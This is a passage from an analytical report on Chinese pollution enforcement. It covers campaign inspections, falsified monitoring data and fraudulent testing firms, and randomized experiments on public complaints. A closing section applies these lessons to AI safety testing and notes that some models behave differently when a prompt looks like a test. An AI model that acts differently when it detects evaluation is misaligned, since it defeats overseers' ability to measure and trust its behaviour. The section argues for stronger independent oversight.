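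Closures also appeal to bureaucrats. One local official told van der Kamp that when inspectors catch a single firm, someone asks which regulator let it pollute, but nobody asks when every firm has to close. Blunt closures may therefore give Beijing short-term control over officials while helping those officials hide their past failures to enforce the rules.

### Sulphur dioxide around power plants

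Karplus and Wu measured how the first round of inspections affected sulphur dioxide levels near coal power plants. They matched 973 plants in 89 cities, across six provinces, with the nearest public air monitor and averaged its hourly readings by week from May 2014 to May 2018. Sulphur dioxide doesn't stay in the air long, so a reading near a plant reflects the plant's recent emissions. In one province they could also compare the monitor readings with those from sensors inside the smokestacks, and the two corresponded closely.

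Their difference-in-differences model, slightly simplified, is

ln(SO₂) = plant effect + time effects + a·Announce + b·Onsite + c·Post + d·Elsewhere

Announce equals 1 in the six weeks before the team arrives, Onsite during the visit, and Post in the months afterwards. Elsewhere equals 1 when a team is visiting another province, at least three months after leaving this one. Each is 0 otherwise. The plant effect controls for lasting differences between sites, and the time effects control for seasons and nationwide trends. Because plants in inspected cities started out with dirtier air, the researchers also reweighted the comparison plants to match them on earlier pollution, ownership, age, local income and other traits.

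Sulphur dioxide fell by 22 to 24% during a visit (25 to 27 log points). Across all of China's cities, the gap between inspected and other cities closed about eight weeks after the teams left. Around the power plants, weekly readings were close to their old level by the twelfth week, though the regressions still show some reduction until 24 to 36 weeks after the visit. Later estimates using a revised method put the fall at 25 to 52% and the reversal at 54 to 62% on average, so some of the improvement may have lasted longer than the first results suggested.

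The plants achieved most of the fall by switching on equipment they already had. About 80% owned a scrubber, a device that removes nearly all the sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas when it works properly. Running one costs as much as a quarter of a generator's profit margin, according to an estimate Karplus and Wu cite in a 2020 revision. To see whether plants also cut production, the researchers looked at nitrogen oxide emissions from plants with no equipment for removing them, because these emissions rise and fall with output. The emissions fell by only 3 to 7% during visits, then rose to 3 to 6% above their earlier level for nearly six months, apparently because plants made up the lost production.

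Managers stopped reducing emissions once the inspectors left, which points to weak incentives. If they simply hadn't known how to reduce emissions, they would have learned during the visit and pollution would have stayed low. Sulphur dioxide is also invisible, so a local regulator can't easily tell when a plant has turned off its scrubber.

How quickly pollution returned depended on which level of government controlled the plant. During visits, state-owned plants under national or provincial authorities cut pollution about as much as other plants. In the first three months or so afterwards, their pollution rose faster, especially if they had scrubbers, but after that the difference disappeared. Managers of plants under city or lower governments may have been less sure that the pressure was over, while managers of plants that outranked the city had less to fear from its environmental bureau.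 Larger plants also reverted faster, but size alone didn't explain the pattern. Beijing seems to have noticed the problem, because the second full round of inspections, which began in 2019, directly covered two companies owned by the central government.

Inviting complaints did little to prolong the effect of inspections. During the visit, plants that drew complaints cut sulphur dioxide by about 7.5% more than others in their city, but then returned to their old levels faster. These plants may have differed in other ways, so experiments that assign citizen appeals at random are better evidence of what such pressure can do. Plants were more likely to draw complaints if they were in richer cities, but not if the air around them was dirtier. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections* (2023), found that people complained about everything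 from barbecue stalls to aluminium smelters. They reported what they could see and smell, and much of a power plant's pollution is invisible and hard to trace.

The thesis also covers the repeat visits that began in 2018, which it finds had a weaker effect. Wu attributes this to plants having learned how serious the campaign was. Where air pollution had returned to its old level after the first visit, residents filed fewer complaints about it the second time, so a temporary cleanup also seems to have made some residents stop reporting to the inspectors. But direct attention from Beijing to the plants that outranked their cities may have made the effect last longer.

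### Studies that find a lasting effect

Other researchers reach more favourable conclusions. Pan and Hong (2022), in *Benefits and costs of campaign-style environmental implementation*, used yearly data from 500 cities between 2009 and 2018 and found that the inspections reduced water pollution by an average of 20.7%. They valued the health benefits at US$12.26 billion or more and found no additional economic cost.

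*Has central environmental protection inspection improved air quality?* (Lin, Long and Yi, 2021) examined official daily air quality readings from 291 cities. Fine and coarse particles, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide fell, carbon monoxide did not change significantly, and ozone rose. The paper concluded that the improvement was sustainable because the campaign strengthened routine enforcement, though the evidence for this mechanism came from an in-depth interview. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) also found that the first round's effect persisted, mainly for coarse particles and sulphur dioxide. The sulphur dioxide finding contradicts the power plant results.

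Inspections may also change local institutions. *Governmental inspection and local legislation on environmental protection* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2022) found that local governments passed more and better environmental laws after an inspection, especially where pollution was worse and existing law was weaker. The effects had already begun to appear in the courts. This is the best evidence that a campaign's effects can last after the inspectors leave, although someone still has to enforce the new laws.

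*Campaign-style enforcement and corporate environmental governance* (Dong, Huang and Li, 2025) finds that heavily polluting companies also raised their environmental investment after inspections. Local governments achieved this mainly by punishing firms and made little use of subsidies. Small firms raised their investment more, and firms in places with close ties between business and government raised it less. But investment is an uncertain sign of cleaner production, since most of the power plants had already paid for scrubbers and their emissions depended on whether they ran them.

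### Why the answers differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure pollution over different periods. If an inspection cuts pollution by 25% for one month and pollution then climbs steadily back over two or three months, the yearly average falls by only 4 or 5%. A fall of 20.7% in yearly data is far too large to come from such a dip, so either water pollution stayed down or something else reduced it in the same places. Pan and Hong's yearly figures can't show which months improved, and they stop a year after the first round ended. Beijing was also making named officials responsible for individual rivers in those years, which makes it harder to attribute the fall to the inspections alone.

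The pollutants differ too, and the effects of inspections may last longer where the easiest way to cut pollution is hard to undo. A power plant can turn its scrubber off in an afternoon, but a city that has closed a riverside workshop or extended its sewers would have to make an effort to restore the old pollution. None of the studies tests this directly. Ozone probably rose because there was less nitrogen oxide pollution from traffic and industry, which destroys ozone in city air. The rise still shows that a single pollutant can give a misleading picture of air quality.

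Data quality may explain some of the rest. The power plant study used government monitors outside the plants, so managers couldn't improve the results by misreporting emissions, though the data still came from the government. Plants' own figures can be much less reliable. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) found that satellite readings showed only about half the reduction that plants reported.

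The hardest problem is finding a comparison group. Every province had been inspected by the end of 2017, so there were no uninspected cities left for judging the longer-term effect. A difference-in-differences study also can't detect deterrence that works everywhere at once. If plants across the country ran their scrubbers more often because inspectors might come, the model would count that improvement as part of the national trend. Karplus and Wu saw hints that some comparison cities may have reduced emissions when visits began elsewhere. Their results are therefore convincing evidence that a visit had little lasting effect on the plants it reached, compared with other plants, but weaker evidence that the whole programme had no lasting effect.

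### The long fall in fine particles

China's air has improved greatly since the central government declared war on pollution, which counts against the view that central rules fail on the ground. The main measure is PM2.5, particles small enough to enter deep into the lungs. AQLI's *China Fact Sheet* (2025), from the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index, uses satellite data to show that PM2.5 fell 40.8% between 2014 and 2023, despite a 3% rise in the final year. The project estimates that the average resident will live 1.8 years longer if the improvement lasts, based on research linking each extra 10 micrograms per cubic metre to a loss of 0.98 years of life. AQLI's *China's air quality policies have swiftly reduced pollution, improved life expectancy* (2025) reports that PM2.5 fell 55.2% in Beijing, and that the world's average pollution would not have declined over the period without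 China.

Figures that start a year earlier and end later show an even larger drop. Tian (2026), in *《中国空气质量改善的健康效应评估2026》发布*, reports estimates by Clean Air Asia and Peking University that the average resident's exposure fell by 57.4%, from 64.4 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 27.4 in 2025. The national average PM2.5 concentration fell another 3.9% from a year earlier in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Wu Jiang (2026), in *前三季度全国PM2.5平均浓度同比下降3.9%*. Officials could have manipulated some of the ground readings, but not the satellite readings. The economy also more than doubled between 2013 and 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *When the New National Standards Meet the 15th Five-Year Plan*, so a shrinking economy didn't cause the drop.

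Pollution bounced back after inspections but still fell over a decade, partly because Beijing was tightening its permanent rules at the same time. Apart from any effect of the inspections, sulphur dioxide around the power plants that Karplus and Wu studied was lower by double-digit percentages in each year from 2016 to 2018 than in 2015. They cite research attributing this to "ultra-low" emission standards, which required plants to cut sulphur dioxide concentrations by a further 65% by 2020. Unlike the month-long inspections, these standards applied all year, to large plants whose smokestacks had automatic sensors.

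Changes in officials' incentives probably also helped. Van der Kamp told Goron that wealthier areas now seem to promote leaders more for environmental performance than for growth. She also noted that while environmental inspections had little long-term effect, pollution fell where there were anti-corruption investigations, perhaps because these disrupted deals between officials and firms. We can't tell from the national fall in pollution how much each of these factors contributed, or how much came from closures. But the fall does show that local officials don't simply ignore Beijing's environmental rules.

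### What indiscriminate closures cost

Closures account for some of the improvement. Between 2010 and 2015, authorities stopped or reduced production at thousands of factories in 269 of China's 287 main cities, and van der Kamp found that this lowered pollution more than conventional regulation did. In Linyi, PM2.5 fell by 25% between January and May 2015, though the closures may explain only part of that drop because northern China's air usually clears in spring.

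A senior Linyi official estimated that the measures eliminated 60,000 jobs in the city and led to defaults on 100 billion yuan (about 15 billion US dollars) of business loans. The city lifted the ban after several months because of a looming debt crisis. In one northern county, closures in the cement industry eliminated 90% of a township's tax revenue and more than half of local employment. These losses are hard to reconcile with Pan and Hong's finding that inspections had no additional economic cost, unless most inspections involved much less drastic measures than the ones van der Kamp studied. *Central inspection teams and the enforcement of environmental regulations in China* (Xiang and van Gevelt, 2020) reconstructed part of the first inspection in Hebei from the accounts of officials, companies and residents. It found that the inspection was effective at identifying and correcting violations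 but inefficient, very resource-intensive and troubling for social justice.

Closures also weaken firms' incentive to obey the law. A firm that has bought treatment equipment gains little from it if the city cuts off its electricity along with everyone else's. After a crackdown on waste recyclers in a southern county, officials urged the surviving factories to move to "cleaner" industrial parks. One owner refused, doubting that paying higher rent would protect the factory from the next crackdown. One park's owner later admitted to van der Kamp that the park had only the most basic infrastructure.

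Beijing now tells local governments not to respond this way. Xinhua reported that before the inspections of October 2026, the central inspection office wrote to the ministries and provinces concerned, forbidding emergency shutdowns and blanket closures staged for the inspectors. The letter also told them to give the people responsible for fixing a problem enough time, and not to punish officials instead of fixing it.

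## How falsified compliance data was detected and reduced

A local official who is about to miss a pollution target can make factories run their treatment equipment, shut them for a few weeks, or change the figure that goes to Beijing. Changing the figure costs least, and it was easy until 2013 because city environmental bureaus ran the air monitors, calculated the daily averages and submitted them, even though Beijing judged the city's leaders by the results.

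The scoring rule determined which figures were worth changing. Cities counted "blue-sky days", on which an air pollution index stayed below 100. From 2006 to 2010, according to Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, a city earned the full 20 points for air quality if more than 85% of its days were blue-sky days, and nothing if fewer than 30% were. In between, the formula was

points = 20 × (share of blue-sky days − 30%) / 55%

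A city with 80% blue-sky days scored 18.2 points and needed 18 more such days for full marks. Each extra day added a tenth of a point, whether the air had improved or a clerk had entered a pollution index of 99 instead of 102. Cutting the index from 300 to 200 earned no points because the day still didn't count as a blue-sky day.

### Too many days just under the limit

Someone faking readings under this rule will probably start with days that almost qualify, because a small change is enough and is unlikely to be noticed. That leaves too many days just below the cutoff and too few just above it. For PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, the cutoff was 150 micrograms per cubic metre. The table shows three invented cities, each with 133 days in this range.

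| PM10 (micrograms) | Honest city | City that closes factories on bad days | City that changes its figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120–130 | 34 | 38 | 34 |
| 130–140 | 30 | 34 | 30 |
| 140–150 | 26 | 28 | 40 |
| 150–160 | 23 | 20 | 9 |
| 160–170 | 20 | 13 | 20 |

Closing factories gives the second city more clean days, but no city can control its air to the nearest microgram. Pollution still varies with the weather, so the city's day counts change gradually across the cutoff. The third city has moved 14 days from just above the cutoff to just below it, so its count drops from 40 days just below to 9 just above.

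Ghanem and Zhang looked for such drops with a test that the economist Justin McCrary published in 2008. It estimates the height of the distribution immediately on each side of the cutoff and compares the two:

θ = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below)

If we use the table's bands as rough heights, θ is ln(23/26) = −0.12 in the honest city, −0.34 in the city that closes factories and −1.49 in the third. The actual test fits a separate curve to each side of the cutoff, so that an ordinary slope isn't counted as a jump.

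The data were confidential daily readings from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. PM10 readings dropped suspiciously at the cutoff in 61 cities, including Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing but not Shanghai. Chance alone would have produced such a drop in five or six cities. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day counted, showed no such pattern. Ghanem and Zhang also compared pairs of similar cities and found that suspicious reporting was more likely on clear days with little wind, when a low figure would have looked plausible.

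The test can't measure how much a city cheated, because a stronger result only gives more confidence that the readings are wrong. It also can't detect a city that takes 30 micrograms off every reading, because the whole distribution then shifts without a break. Ghanem and Zhang thought cheating that left no break was unlikely in practice, but later evidence suggests that cities did much more than adjust borderline days.

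### Power plant monitors against a satellite

Independent measurements can expose false figures that look smooth. Karplus and colleagues found that satellite data showed about half the reduction in sulphur dioxide that power plants had reported. Their study relied on a July 2014 deadline, from which existing coal plants had to meet a lower limit on sulphur dioxide in their exhaust. The limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, but to 50 in "key regions", mainly around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta.

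Monitors inside the smokestacks recorded pollutant concentrations every hour, and the plants uploaded them to a public website. The researchers compared these figures with NASA satellite readings for a 35-kilometre circle around each plant. They kept only 35 plants, in four provinces, that each had at least half the power plant capacity in their circle.

| Change after the deadline | Plants' monitors | Satellite |
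|---|---|---|
| Most regions | −28% | −19% |
| Key regions | −40% | No change |

A gap between the two columns isn't suspicious in itself, because the satellite also measures sulphur dioxide from everything else in the circle, which dilutes the effect of one plant's improvement. When the researchers kept only plants with at least 70% of local capacity, both datasets showed a fall of about 24% outside the key regions, but the discrepancy remained inside them.

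Plants in key regions had the hardest limit to meet, and the penalties for falsifying data were historically lower than those for exceeding the limit, so managers with old equipment had a reason to falsify. Reported compliance in these regions also improved substantially after gaps in the data, which lasted 19 days on average. But many plants either reported honestly or didn't falsify enough to hide their violations, since the share of hours in which they reported meeting the limit fell from 100% to about half.

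The key-region result comes from a small sample, and its margin of error includes a real fall of up to about 18%. Plants may also have moved production to boilers without monitors, which would create the same discrepancy even if every reading was accurate. Only 16% of the plants in the four provinces were isolated enough to study. A satellite that passes over once a day may not detect that a plant turns its scrubber off at night, and its data don't cover discharges into rivers.

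### The same instruments under new control

In 2013 and 2014, China's central government took over air pollution reporting from local bureaus. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, call this reform automation, but the equipment and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same. Previously, the bureaus submitted figures that nobody validated. They could drop the worst hours by blaming faulty equipment, because a daily average needed only 12 hours of readings. The reform raised that minimum to 20 hours and sent readings to the central government and the public in real time. The new system also raised an alert when neighbouring stations disagreed.

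The study covers 654 stations in 123 cities. It uses a regression discontinuity design, like the study of rivers upstream and downstream of monitoring stations, but the dividing line is the date a city's data connection changed. Reported PM10 jumped at that date by 35 micrograms, or 35% of the average afterwards, though changing the connection should not have made the air dirtier. The published version puts the increase at 28.2 micrograms, about 30%, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). Satellite measurements of haze and readings from US consulates in five cities didn't change at that time.

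Some cities might have switched before their deadline, in a season when pollution was falling, to hide the jump. In cities that waited for the deadline, the increase was even larger, at 57 micrograms. Reported pollution was still well above its old level up to a year later. Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities. It was statistically significant in 33 of them and exceeded 75 micrograms in 12.

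Lowering figures on borderline days can't explain an increase this large. If the third city in the invented table lowered its figure by 10 micrograms on each of 14 days, its yearly average would fall by only 0.4 micrograms. Cities must have lowered their figures on a large share of days, or left out many of their dirtiest hours. The threshold test had detected only part of a much larger problem. After automation, the readings no longer bunched below the official limits.

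The two studies disagree about which cities cheated most. Ghanem and Zhang found stronger evidence against richer and more densely populated cities, while Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer and more polluted ones. The studies cover different periods and use different measures. Ghanem and Zhang ranked cities by statistical confidence, and Greenstone and colleagues ranked them by the size of the jump. Richer cities may have adjusted only the days that counted while poorer ones lowered all their readings, but neither study tests this.

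The automation method works only where control of the data changes on a known date, and it can't detect cheating that continues afterwards. It also can't distinguish an invented number from a convenient omission. Another 49 cities had stopped reporting PM10 for more than two months before the switch, so their figures from before and after it weren't comparable. In the cities with data, online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled after automation, which suggests that the old figures had misled residents too, though publicity about smog increased at the same time.

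### Officials who tampered with the air intake

A bureau that could no longer edit the readings could still interfere with the air that reached the instrument. In early 2016, officials in Xi'an, the capital of Shaanxi province, stuffed a monitoring station's sampling devices with cotton. According to a case summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the head of monitoring in Chang'an district had kept a key and memorised a password while the station was moving to a university rooftop. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that he and his subordinates stuffed the devices 28 times in about a month. He told the court that the director of the district's environmental bureau had ordered him to do whatever it took to lower the readings.

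Officials in Beijing noticed the false data because the station's readings differed from those at neighbouring stations. On the evening of 5 March, PM10 at the station fell from 361 to 213 micrograms in three hours, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. The next afternoon it jumped from 188 to 426 within an hour, while the nearby average barely changed. By then the ministry had used some of the false readings in its ranking of 74 cities.

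In June 2017 a court sentenced the director, the monitoring chief and three subordinates to between 15 and 22 months in prison for disrupting a computer information system. The court reasoned that the sampling device was part of the system, so blocking it with cotton counted as disruption. China's top court later designated the ruling Guiding Case 104, which other courts are expected to consult. Two officials from another district of Xi'an also went to prison.

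These sentences did not stop officials in Linfen, in the neighbouring province of Shanxi. China Daily reports that people there tampered with six stations more than 100 times in the year from April 2017. Beijing had summoned the city government over air pollution in January 2017, and in March the head of the environmental bureau asked an official to find ways to "beautify" the data. China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data* reports that the people who tampered with the stations were promised 3,000 yuan a month and given masks and helmets to hide their faces. A court convicted 16 people. The national monitoring centre reported the abnormal data only in March 2018, perhaps because comparing neighbouring stations works less well when several of them give false readings.

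Others cleaned the air around the equipment instead of tampering with it. Caixin's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018) reports that officials at a high-tech park in Xinyu, Jiangxi province, received warnings and demerits, and a water-truck driver lost his job. The ministry admitted that punishments for such interference were ineffective.

### Factories and the testing firms they pay

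Besides readings from city air monitoring stations, regulators need data on each factory's emissions, which the factory supplies itself or hires a firm to produce. Caixin's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reported that inspectors in northern China had found consultants who specialised in false emissions data. During a smog alert in the steel city of Tangshan in March 2021, a monitoring contractor's staff destroyed monitoring devices to help a steel company evade restrictions, Sixth Tone reported. Thirteen people from another Tangshan steelmaker and a monitoring company went on trial that October, according to Caixin's *Steel Company Employees Indicted for Falsifying Emissions Data* (2021).

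Testing firms depend on clients who want good results. A Chongqing company, known in the case report only as K, issued 167 false reports between March 2021 and June 2023, worth about 640,000 yuan in total. According to 凤凰网重庆's *重庆一公司伪造167份监测报告，三人获刑！* (2026), K's staff visited the factories but swapped or diluted samples, replaced failed results with those from new tests, and changed the clocks on their instruments so that samples taken at the same time appeared to come from different hours.

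An environmental inspector discovered the altered clocks during a visit to one of K's clients. To show that this was fraud rather than sloppy procedure, prosecutors compared K's sampling records with motorway checkpoint data, the clients' gate logs and the employees' phones. Such comparisons can expose a report whose numbers look normal, but they take months for a single firm and can't establish what the factory actually emitted.

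The national carbon market had the same weakness. Power plants that didn't test the carbon content of their coal had to assume a high default value, so a low test result saved them money. In March 2022 the environment ministry publicly named four consulting and testing firms for offences such as altering coal test reports and preparing false samples. A single plant's carbon dioxide emissions are particularly hard to measure by satellite because they are small next to the amount already in the air.

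Fraud by testing firms is still widespread. 金融界's *生态环境部部署全国严打生态环境监测机构造假，专项整治已查处1968家第三方机构* (2026), a machine-generated news item, reports that 1,968 firms have been punished since October 2022 and 167 cases sent for criminal prosecution, about one for every twelve firms. It also describes cases exposed by state television, including a firm that passed off villagers' drinking water as groundwater from seven monitoring wells and an employee of another firm who played white noise in an office instead of measuring noise at a building site. Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026) reports that the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, called the problem serious in September 2026 when he announced a new campaign, in which testing firms are first asked to inspect themselves.

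Li Xiaocong reports in *江西“利剑”出鞘严打环境监测造假 立案查处20家机构* (2026) that officials in Jiangxi province checked more than 70 monitoring firms on site in 2026, opened cases against 20 and found about 1,500 false reports. Officials may have started with firms they suspected, so these figures don't show that over a quarter of all firms cheat. Random checks would give a better estimate. Shanghai drew 113 testing bodies by lot for its 2025 inspection, a tenth of the city's total, according to its market regulator's *市市场监管局等10个部门关于2025年度检验检测机构“双随机、一公开”监督抽查工作情况的通报* (2026).

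### Heavier penalties since 2025

The State Council issued its first regulation on environmental monitoring, Decree 820, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A testing firm that falsifies data faces a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan. In serious cases, it faces a fine of up to 2 million yuan and a ban from the business. The managers and staff responsible also face fines and a five-year ban, which rises to ten years in serious cases and to life if they commit a crime. A polluting company can be fined up to 1 million yuan for faking its own data.

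K's reports were worth 640,000 yuan, so even the top fine would have deterred the company only if it had expected about a one-in-three chance of paying it. The bans and the risk of prison probably matter more. The regulation also makes detection easier by requiring companies to install video cameras at their main monitoring points, connect them to the regulator's network and keep original records for at least five years. It bars testing firms from accepting conflicting commissions, but polluters can still choose and pay the firms that test them.

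The threshold for prosecution has fallen as well. In March 2026 the top court and prosecutor's office revised their interpretation of the criminal law on pollution, according to China Central Television. Illegal income of 300,000 yuan was already enough to convict a testing firm's staff of providing false certificates. Now 100,000 yuan is enough if they issued a large number of false certificates within a year. At K's average price, a firm reaches the lower threshold after about 26 reports instead of 78. The interpretation covers people who test or verify greenhouse gas emissions, and the revision added vehicle and soil testers. In August the new environmental code raised the top fine for false vehicle emission tests from 500,000 to 2 million yuan, according to the environmental bureau of Changzhi, a city in Shanxi.

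In September 2026 five central bodies, including the police and the top court, ordered further measures. Xinhua lists automatic screening for abnormal data, rewards for whistleblowers, penalties for companies along the chain, and new checks on firms already punished. It is less certain that local offices will use the heavier penalties. In April 2026, for example, a district office of Shenzhen's environmental bureau found that a firm had reported moisture readings in three reports without taking samples. The office issued a rectification order and recorded that the firm had no similar violation in the past year.

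### Applying the lessons to AI safety tests

The best evidence supports taking control of the readings away from the people they affect. Reported pollution jumped when Beijing took control, even though the instruments stayed the same, and the larger upstream-downstream gap at automatic river stations is consistent with this. Independent measurements made it possible to prove the old figures wrong. The case for criminal liability is weaker because no study here separates its effect from that of better detection, and Linfen's officials kept falsifying data for months after the Xi'an verdicts. But the threat of prison probably still matters where the central government has no instruments, because firms can treat fines as a business expense.

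AI developers who test their own models for dangerous capabilities are in much the same position as a city bureau before 2013. Outsiders have no equivalent of satellite data for measuring what a model inside a company can do. Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can test it, and if the weights are public, they don't need the company's permission. They can then check many of the developer's claims independently, though often only after the release that the developer's test was supposed to inform. They can't check models that the company only uses internally.

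Outsiders also can't tell which results a developer left out. Like K, it could repeat a test until the model passed, or it could test one version and release another. It could also make a half-hearted attempt to draw out a dangerous capability, then report the results accurately. Some models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring sulphur dioxide.

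Looking for scores bunched just above a pass mark might work for chatbot filings, where a regulator could compare hundreds of results, but it would be useless for the handful of developers with the most capable models. A central agency could follow the 2013 reform more closely by keeping the test questions secret, running the tests itself and receiving the results directly. The developer would still supply the model, just as officials in Xi'an still controlled the air intake, so the agency would also have to check that it was testing the version in use.

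Decree 820 and the criminal interpretation cover only environmental data. A similar rule for AI could require developers to keep the original logs of every safety test, including failed ones, so that inspectors could check published results against them, as Chongqing's prosecutors did with gate records and motorway data.

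## Field experiments on public pressure and outside monitoring

A local bureau may not act on violations even when it has accurate readings. China's environment ministry automatically monitors 24,620 large plants, which produce over 75% of the country's industrial emissions. Since 2013 local governments have had to publish the hourly readings online, so the public can see a violation as soon as the bureau can. Yet in 2019 more than a third of these plants broke an emission limit.

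We can't tell from the inspection studies whether outside pressure would make the bureaus enforce those limits. A central inspection combines complaint hotlines with surprise visits and threats to officials' careers, and any of these could explain a fall in pollution. Residents also choose which plants to complain about. If they complain after an unusually bad week, pollution will probably fall anyway, making the complaint look effective. Complaints will look useless if most of them are about well-connected plants that ignore every rule.

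Random assignment removes this problem. When a lottery decides which plants face complaints, the two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. If one group later pollutes less, by more than chance would explain, the complaints caused the difference.

### Private complaints and public posts

Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues ran such a lottery across all 24,620 plants from May to December 2020 (*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, 2024). According to their 2022 working paper, an algorithm checked each day whether each plant's average emissions over the previous 24 hours exceeded its limit. Because sensors often give abnormally high readings after production stops, 12 graduate students then checked each case by hand, without knowing which group the plant belonged to. They confirmed 5,366 of 12,596 apparent violations, counting a run of consecutive days as one. These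 came from 2,363 plants, under a tenth of the total.

The lottery put one seventh of the plants in a control group, and nobody in the experiment complained about those plants. For five sevenths, a volunteer complained privately after a violation. Depending on the plant, the volunteer phoned the company, used the government's complaint website or hotline, or sent the city's environmental bureau a direct message on Weibo, a social media platform similar to Twitter. For the last seventh, a volunteer posted the complaint publicly on Weibo and tagged the bureau's account. Public and private complaints had nearly identical wording. The volunteers, whom the researchers recruited through three environmental organisations, filed 2,941 complaints, at most one a week about any plant.

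| Response to a violation | Violations per 10,000 plant-days | Sulphur dioxide concentration | COD concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 94 | | |
| Private complaint | 71 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Public post | 36 | −12.2% | −3.7% |

Public posts cut violations by about 62%, and private complaints cut them by about 24%. These are averages over every plant in a group, including the great majority that never broke a limit and so never faced a complaint. Almost all of the improvement came from plants that had broken a limit in the seven weeks before the experiment.

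The plants complied by a wide margin, with many in the public group emitting less than 40% of the limit. Buntaine and colleagues had accompanied inspectors on a few visits and noticed that nearly all large plants already had the necessary equipment but sometimes switched it off to save energy. Complying mostly meant running it, as with the power plants' scrubbers during central inspections. State-owned companies responded at least as strongly as private ones, although the river study had found no significant productivity loss among state-owned ones.

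The results cover only the months when volunteers were complaining, so they don't show whether plants switched their equipment off again afterwards, as the power plants did when the inspectors left.

### Why the public posts worked better

A private complaint gave the bureau the same facts as a public post, so information can't explain the difference in their effects. A public post also reaches the company as well as the regulator, but that can't explain the difference either, because privately contacting both achieved little more than contacting one.

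Bureau staff in two provinces suggested a reason before the experiment began. They told the researchers that a main aim of their work was to prevent unrest over pollution. Several bureau directors had lost their jobs over such unrest, so staff watched social media and tried to settle problems before more people noticed.

To test this, the researchers paid a marketing company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to half of the public posts. Without this promotion, posts received fewer than one on average. Bureaus replied to 15.5% of the ordinary posts, and the reply rate was about 6 percentage points higher for promoted ones. Promoted posts were also over 60% more likely to draw a reply with proof of an on-site inspection or audit. This evidence comes from what bureaus posted, so some of them may have publicised more of their inspections without carrying out more.

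In half of the private Weibo messages, volunteers threatened to take the matter to a higher level of government if the bureau did nothing. The threat made no measurable difference. *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier experiment by Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), which had suggested that local governments respond more to concerns that might reach the centre. Perhaps the threat was weak here because the environment ministry already had the emissions data.

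The 2024 article concludes that public posts shift regulators' attention from promoting growth to avoiding unrest. If so, the posts' effect depends on what the public might get angry about, which may not be what causes the most harm. The volunteers complained about violations that instruments had detected, many of them invisible to residents. Most other complaints in the same months were about smells and dirty water and didn't name a company.

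### Did the bureaus neglect other plants?

A bureau that sends its inspectors to the plants named on Weibo might have to neglect the rest. To check for this, the researchers included 95% of plants in the complaint groups in some cities and only 70% in others. If bureaus had merely shifted their effort from one plant to another, control plants should have polluted more in the 95% cities than in the 70% cities.

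Among plants that could face complaints, violations were 20% lower in the 95% cities, and sulphur dioxide in the city air was about 3.5% lower. Both results are statistically weak, but the second comes from air monitors that the plants don't control, which makes it less likely that plants had falsified their own readings. The researchers also checked the plants' data for missing hours and implausibly low figures and found no increase in either.

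Buntaine and colleagues infer that weak enforcement comes largely from a lack of public pressure and is unlikely to result from limited capacity, but their experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Its 2,941 complaints were spread over 333 cities and eight months, or about one per city per month. Other people filed 271,859 pollution complaints in the same period, so the experiment added only about 1% to the bureaus' workload. A bureau could absorb that without neglecting other complaints. In the working paper, the researchers also estimate that public complaints about every violation would prevent nearly 51,000 violations, but bureaus might pay less attention to such complaints if they received them every day.

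### Rating city governments

Outsiders can also put pressure on the regulator by publishing how well it does its job. Anderson and colleagues tested this with the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, a Chinese environmental organisation. Since 2008, national rules have required local governments to publish information such as companies' violations, emissions data and responses to complaints. The institute scores cities out of 100 on how well they do this. A city that fully meets the legal requirements gets 60 points, and it can earn the rest by making the information timely and easy to use.

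The researchers chose 50 cities that nobody had rated before, paired them by their initial scores and randomly picked one from each pair. They published the scores of these 25 cities and mailed reports to their environmental bureaus. They also scored the other 25 but did not disclose those scores.

| Average score | 2014 (before) | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ratings | 39.9 | 48.8 | 53.4 |
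| Secret ratings | 39.8 | 41.5 | 46.3 |

Publication raised scores by about 7 points in both years, though the second-year result falls just short of statistical significance. Scores also rose in the secretly rated cities, probably because Beijing was tightening its requirements. Some of that rise may have come from the experiment itself, since having another rated city in the same province raised a city's score almost as much as being rated. If so, the 7-point gap understates the effect.

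But an average Chinese city would probably improve less, because the researchers deliberately chose cities that an earlier statistical model predicted would respond well. Cities dominated by a few large firms responded least, although this finding is tentative because the sample had only 50 cities. Even the rated cities averaged less than the 60 points that full legal compliance would have earned. The scores also measure disclosure rather than pollution, and a city can publish a complete list of violations without punishing any of them.

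The ratings more likely produced this result by making it easier for higher levels of government to check on cities than by stirring public anger. Weibo users in the rated cities did not post more about pollution, and none of the 20 city officials the researchers interviewed described significant public pressure over disclosure. Scoring one city took about a week of work, and a local scholar said that the government above had inspected disclosure only once in two years. But only five of the ten officials interviewed in rated cities had heard of the rating, so the monitoring explanation is plausible but not proven.

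The two experiments suggest that outsiders can help in different ways. In one, the ministry already had the factories' hourly emissions data, and the volunteers added publicity. In the other, nobody had a reliable overview of what cities disclosed, so the ratings gave city officials' superiors new information.

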